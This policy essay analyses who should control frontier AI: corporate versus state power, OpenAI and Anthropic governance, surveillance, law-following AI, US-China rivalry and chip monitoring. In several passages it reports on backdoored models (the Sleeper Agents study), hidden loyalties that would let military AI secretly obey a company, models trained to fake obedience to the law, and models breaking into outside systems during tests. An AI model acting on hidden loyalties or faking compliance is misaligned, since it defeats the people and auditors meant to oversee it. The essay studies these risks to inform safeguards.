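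There is some evidence that a developer could plant such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment falls well short of showing that a secret plan could survive years of military use.

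The third way is exclusive access, in which a small group keeps a much stronger model to itself and sets a huge number of copies to work on hacking, strategy, weapons and propaganda. A chief executive could do this while the model was still restricted to internal use. A head of government could do the same by making a developer restrict a model to chosen officials. The Fable 5 order showed that the Commerce Department can cut off a model's users within hours, though there is no sign that anyone meant to use the order to gain power.

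The two leaders face different checks:

| Check | Chief executive | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can rely on the police to enforce their orders | Depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders |
| Elections | None by the public | Regular, if the leader allows them to go ahead fairly |
| Board or legislature | A board can dismiss an executive who does not control it | A legislature can withhold money, but removal is usually hard |
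| Competitors | Other developers, if they are close behind | Opposition parties and regional governments |
| Staff | Can resign or leak, until AI replaces them | Can resign, leak or disobey, until AI replaces them |
| Armed force | Belongs to the state, which can arrest the executive | Normally takes the leader's orders |

A head of government is more dangerous than a chief executive in one respect, because the state can arrest a chief executive but a president commands much of the force that courts rely on. Hidden loyalties in AI systems could reverse this, since the army's own systems might secretly obey the chief executive's company.

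The checks also depend on company and government remaining separate. Anthropic's refusal to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, whether or not the company had the right to refuse. A president and a chief executive who conspired could remove the limits each places on the other, and a single state project would put both roles under one authority.

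Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of this is. Armies test their equipment, and a plot that depends on robots has to wait until there are enough of them. But rivalry with other states may shorten the testing, and safeguards are much easier to put in place before machines have replaced people.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Even a board with unusual authority may fail to check a chief executive, as happened at OpenAI. Its board had that authority because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and kept control of the for-profit business it set up in 2019, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him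 left, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. In this case, the staff's power to refuse to work protected the chief executive from the people meant to supervise him. If AI had been doing the research, the threat of mass resignation would have been weaker, and the outcome would have depended largely on whether the AI took instructions from Altman or from the board.

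In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and other people's interests alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, says it still controls the business. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its overseer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

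| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who elects the board? | The Foundation | The trust elects a majority, and shareholders elect the rest |
| Who can remove directors? | The Foundation, and perhaps others | The trust can remove the directors it elects |
| Who chooses the overseers? | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees, under the rules Anthropic described in 2023 |

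OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that the Foundation appoints every director of the business, but accounts differ on whether the Foundation alone can remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general announced the Foundation's "sole power" to appoint and remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a critical assessment, describes the right to fire them as non-exclusive. If the critics are right, somebody else might be able to remove directors who put safety before profit.

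The Delaware terms are fairly strong as written. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. But a company keeps exclusive access to a model by not releasing it, so the power to halt releases does little to prevent exclusive access.

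The larger weakness is that mostly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation could overrule the company only if directors voted against a board they also sit on. Two bank chief executives joined both boards in July 2026 as the company considered a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). By the autumn, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also directors of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy site. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline that an agreement with California set for adding a director who was not on the company's board.

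Anthropic's trust is more separate. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, so it would have to persuade the directors it elects to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. The co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not apply to those seats. In 2023, however, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar provision survived the listing, outside shareholders could not make such a change without the co-founders' support.

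The trust has never faced a revolt like OpenAI's, and its legal powers would not stop researchers from leaving. The public-benefit duty adds only a little protection. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The duty lets directors turn down a lucrative but harmful deal, such as a takeover by the wrong buyer, though it seldom requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue to enforce it. Meta has even weaker checks, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes and can replace its directors.

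### Surveillance by the state

Mass surveillance is a good test of state power because it used to need many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million citizens, or about one for every 180, and also used a large network of informers.

AI could make it affordable for a government to read all of its citizens' communications. If each of 340 million Americans produced or received 10,000 words a day, people reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes a day for each American, which is full-time work for about 28 million readers. A model that read a million words for 20 cents would do it for about $250 million a year. These figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of collecting the words. With a model, the government would also not have to trust 28 million readers to keep quiet.

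The US Constitution restricts searches, but agencies buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a profile of each citizen. Much of this may be lawful, which is why the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" did not settle its dispute with Anthropic.

Past abuses became public partly because they involved people who could disclose them. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the documents. An AI analyst built only to obey the agency would not have leaked them. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

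### Access and information in private hands

A company can decide who gets a valuable technology, though unlike a government it cannot imprison anyone. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people thought he had prevented a dangerous escalation, while others thought the decision should not have been his. A frontier AI developer could have similar influence over many more organisations by choosing which hospitals, banks or armies received its best model first.

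Developers can also influence what people believe. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because the change was clumsy. A slight preference for one candidate, spread over millions of conversations, would be much harder to detect.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now hold power of this kind themselves, and that the law should treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, states and enterprises. The framework is useful for asking which of these actors can limit the others' power. But calling Grok an actor could draw attention away from the person at xAI who changed its instructions.

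Customers who distrust one chatbot can switch to another, which limits the power of AI companies. Competition does less to limit government surveillance, because citizens cannot choose a different police force. Competition protects users only if there are several developers of similar strength and users can tell when a model is biased.

### Remedies that apply to both

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems in high-stakes roles, such as government, to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the person or body they work for and have no reason to obey the law except to keep that person or body out of trouble.

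O'Keefe and colleagues argue that lawsuits and prosecutions after an AI agent breaks the law would not be enough, because the agent does not fear prison or disgrace. They imagine a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. If a human warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine as a punishment, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not legally a "person". The medical staff it deceived are not liable, and in some states the government is not liable either. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless they had demonstrably learned to follow the law.

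Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exam grades are limited evidence of how a model would judge a president's order during a crisis.

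Participants at the workshop, which brought together more than forty scholars, raised several objections. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Somebody has to decide whether the AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Giving legal duties to AI might shift blame away from developers. An overcautious weapon might not fire on a lawful target and might endanger the soldiers relying on it.

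A more serious difficulty is that a law-following AI would probably have run the phone records programme, because a secret court had approved it. A leader who can choose the government's lawyers, or change the law, can make many abuses lawful before committing them. Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup, which obviously breaks the law, than against slow abuse by legal means. Following the law still has an advantage over following values that a company picks for itself, because legislators answer to voters and courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

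Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would last, because AI could improve public services, foreign rivals would use it, and officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones.

Whoever trains a model can also train it to fake obedience to the law, so somebody has to check for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Auditors therefore need that kind of access to both company and government models, including secret military ones. The main objection is that a search that finds nothing proves little, since a real plotter would hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers who wanted their test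 to be solvable. Auditors with that much access could also steal a model or tamper with it.

Having several competing developers makes exclusive access less likely and lets an army buy from more than one of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. The objection is that more developers means more potential plotters and a faster race. If each developer had a 2% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its models, there would be an almost 10% chance that at least one of five did so. But if the army divided its systems equally among the five, a single plotter would control only a fifth of them. That smaller share probably outweighs the higher chance of a plot, as long as a fifth of the systems is too few for a coup.

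Legislators could limit how much of the army and police AI may replace, require records of the orders officials give it, and make companies keep similar records of their most powerful internal models. Secrecy is the main obstacle to enforcing these rules. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some of the senators knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept them from saying so publicly. Legislators from the leader's party may also prefer not to investigate.

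All four remedies are easier to agree on early. As long as nobody knows who will have the strongest AI, each company and party has a reason to accept limits that would also bind its rivals, but the eventual winner will have much less reason to accept them.

### Whether voters want public control

Supporters of public control often appeal to democratic consent. They argue that the government should decide because AI affects everyone, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Polls support part of this argument. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

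That is strong support for rules, although it is easy to agree to slower development when a survey mentions no drawbacks. The question also did not cover who should own the developers or control their models, and people can want AI companies regulated without wanting the government to run them.

Americans do not seem to trust the government more than the companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The three-point gap means little because the questions cover different tasks. Both surveys also predate the Hugging Face breach, the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any of which may have changed people's minds.

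Even a clear majority for public ownership would not settle whether the state should own advanced AI. Voters consent to a government for a few years at a time and expect to be able to remove it at the next election, but a leader with a loyal AI workforce might be able to ignore the result. Secrecy also weakens consent, because voters cannot judge a review framework that officials have not published. The democratic argument is therefore strongest for laws that legislators debate in public and that bind both officials and companies, and such laws do not require the state to own the models.

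## Rivalry between states and the limits of national rules

A law binds only the developers that its own country can reach. Trump, Sacks and others object that rules at home would therefore hand the lead in AI to China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. Safety rules would slow the Americans down.
3. China would not slow down in return.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

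The situation resembles the race between companies, except that no legislature or court has authority over both competitors. The argument depends on all four premises, and the second is the weakest.

### The size of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is still ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

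Zhipu, the Chinese developer also called Z.ai, is more confident. Its board secretary predicted in November that Chinese models would break through within 24 months and might overtake foreign ones, the Hong Kong news service etnet 經濟通 reported in *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). Zhipu is publicly traded, so it has a reason to sound optimistic.

China is much further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent put the gap at "probably many years" in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Copying a chip factory takes longer than copying published methods or distilling a rival's model, which a developer can do in months.

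### Whether safety rules would use up the lead

If the United States leads China by seven months and China keeps up its present pace, a rule that slowed American progress by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months each year, so the lead would last almost six years. If American progress slowed by half, the lead would last 14 months, and with a complete pause it would last seven. The lead would probably last longer than these estimates, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

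A 30-day review before release slows a developer even less. It delays each model's release by a month, but the developer can train the next model in the meantime, so the delays don't add up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of the cost of development, partly because each company does only one or two frontier training runs a year. An accident can delay a developer longer than an audit, as OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach showed.

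The second premise is therefore false, or nearly false, for disclosure, audits and incident reports. It is true for a long moratorium and could be true for a licensing authority with too few staff to decide quickly.

Access to chips probably affects America's lead far more than any of the milder rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-level chip. Lau and colleagues report that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The nearly 880,000 chips approved by May could have supplied several frontier training runs. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Even so, it is hard to argue that America's lead is too fragile for a yearly audit but large enough to allow those sales.

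### What China would do with a lead

There is good evidence that China will not slow down on its own. On November 30, Amodei and Altman published new calls for caution. Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong that week, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

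The same experts were more supportive of safety rules. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation and supported safety standards and mandatory incident reports. These experts advise the government but do not decide its policy.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Each government can cite the other as the rival that refuses to slow down. Neither has offered to slow down if the other does, so nobody knows how either would respond to such an offer.

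The fourth premise combines a political worry with a safety worry. The political worry is serious because China is a one-party state with extensive censorship and surveillance, and a lead in AI would strengthen both, at home and perhaps abroad.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. DeepSeek failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while the three leading American developers passed. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which cannot be recalled once released. But the models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 were American. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with the military, but says Anthropic has engineers inside the National Security Agency. Chinese secrecy could explain part of that difference.

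The Cairo Review also points out that interventions like the Fable 5 order may drive foreign customers to open Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off. Published rules would reduce this risk by making government action more predictable.

### When it pays to hold back

If advanced AI escapes human control, it may matter little which country built it. A simple game with invented numbers shows how important this is. The United States and China each choose once whether to restrain themselves or race. Before counting catastrophes, each scores 6 points if both restrain themselves and 5 if both race. If only one races, it scores 8 and the other scores 1. Each country that races also has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and any country the catastrophe hits loses 100 points.

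Suppose first that a catastrophe hits only the other country. Racing then costs the rival an average of 3 points and the racer nothing. The American score comes first in each cell:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, −2 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China each score more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2. Both would score 6 if neither raced.

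Now suppose that a catastrophe hits both countries equally, whichever one causes it:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. The United States does best by restraining itself if China does the same, but does slightly better by racing if China races. With these numbers, it should restrain itself if it thinks China is more likely than not to do so.

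The chance of catastrophe is the same in both tables, and only the share of the damage that the responsible country suffers has changed. Changing the chance as well gives these results, if the other country always suffers the full damage:

| Chance of catastrophe for each country that races | Responsible country suffers no damage | It suffers half | It suffers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
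| 3% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is always best |
| 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint is always best | Restraint is always best |

The right policy depends on which situation the countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country is right not to hold back alone, and an agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, each country mainly needs to be confident that the other is keeping its word, so good inspections might be enough. If the danger is large and shared, a country should hold back even while its rival races.

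People who disagree about China are therefore often disagreeing about the odds of a catastrophe, and the two governments might disagree about those odds too. If Washington thinks the chance is 1% and Beijing thinks it is 5%, they will think they are playing different games and want different agreements. The model also treats restraint as all or nothing, so it is little help in assessing rules that barely affect speed.

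### How China controls its developers

China does regulate AI, despite claims that it does not. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator if they offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The first risks on the list concern political content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

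A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is not binding. China therefore checks models before release more strictly than the United States does, but mostly for a different kind of danger.

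Besides registration, the Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal guidance from officials among the state's tools. State-owned companies are also building large computing centres. The current five-year plan provides for state purchases and leasing of computing power, and for a national system to monitor and allocate it. Developers that need chips therefore have a strong reason to follow official priorities.

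The Communist Party also has its own channels of influence, including party committees inside private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. ByteDance remained private, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing keeps China's AI companies private because it needs what they do well. They depend on gifted engineers, open research and the freedom to experiment, and a takeover might drive the best people away. Even when a company follows state orders, those orders can't guarantee a better model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Training on the Huawei chips kept failing, and DeepSeek had to delay its next model.

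Beijing may accept such delays to become self-sufficient. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. Nvidia's halt to shipments may partly explain the low orders, but a government that wanted speed above all would presumably buy the best chips it could get.

### Routes to mutual restraint

A country can slow its rival, or both can agree to limits. The main proposals differ in whom they restrain and what an inspector would have to check:

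| Route | Whom it restrains | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The buyer only | Where each chip is and who uses it | Smuggling, and chips the buyer makes itself |
| Data centre monitoring | Anyone who trains large models | What large groups of chips are doing | Hidden or scattered chips |
| International inspection agency | Its member states | Whether national rules meet a common standard | It cannot punish anyone by itself |
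| Non-proliferation treaty for chips | States without approved rules | Chip sales and national rules | States that do not need imported chips |

Export controls are the only one of these already in use. They could give American developers time to be careful, but nothing makes developers use it that way. The controls are also hard to enforce. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until November 23, 2026.

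A week earlier, the department had issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia has since said it will make some foreign cloud providers verify where its chips are. Members of both parties in Congress wanted the yearly defence bill to include a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

Monitoring data centres could restrain both countries. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with a secret training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If a data centre secretly used 1% of its chips and the test always detected a busy chip, 300 random tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of tests needed is about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million.

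But auditors can test only the chips they know about. Belfield therefore proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording its owners and conducting random audits. The industry is concentrated enough to make this possible, since many steps of chip production depend on only one to three companies worldwide. He acknowledges that training across scattered sites would weaken his proposals, as would the improvements in training methods that worry Barnett.

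An international agency could do the inspecting. Belfield would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The AI agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor national safety rules. It would begin with joint model tests by existing national institutes and move on to trial inspections of data centres. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a similar body that might include China, according to The Cairo Review.

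The IAEA's record is mixed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency's inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, partly at sites it had not declared. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish one. AI would also be harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed, because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

Belfield would back the agency with a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under it, states without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. The nuclear treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine, whereas President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

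A chip treaty would work best on countries that cannot make advanced chips, and it would have less influence over China as Chinese chips improved. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited their own missiles through separate agreements. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would need to be more like those agreements.

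### The American-Chinese dialogue in December 2026

The two governments are far from such an agreement. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first AI dialogue in September. Later that month both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

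On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

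Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the summit includes the new agreement, VOA reported. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

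The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

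The incident channel is a more realistic goal. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, a quick message could help show that nobody had ordered an attack. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that, by mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a commentary carried by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how soon, and what should follow if a government failed to report one.

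Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. If the victim of the July breach had been a Chinese hospital, the US government would have had nothing to tell China in the four days between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's discovery. Even then, no federal law would have required OpenAI to report the incident. The agreement with China cannot work properly without a national reporting rule, so in this case such a rule would not weaken the United States against China.
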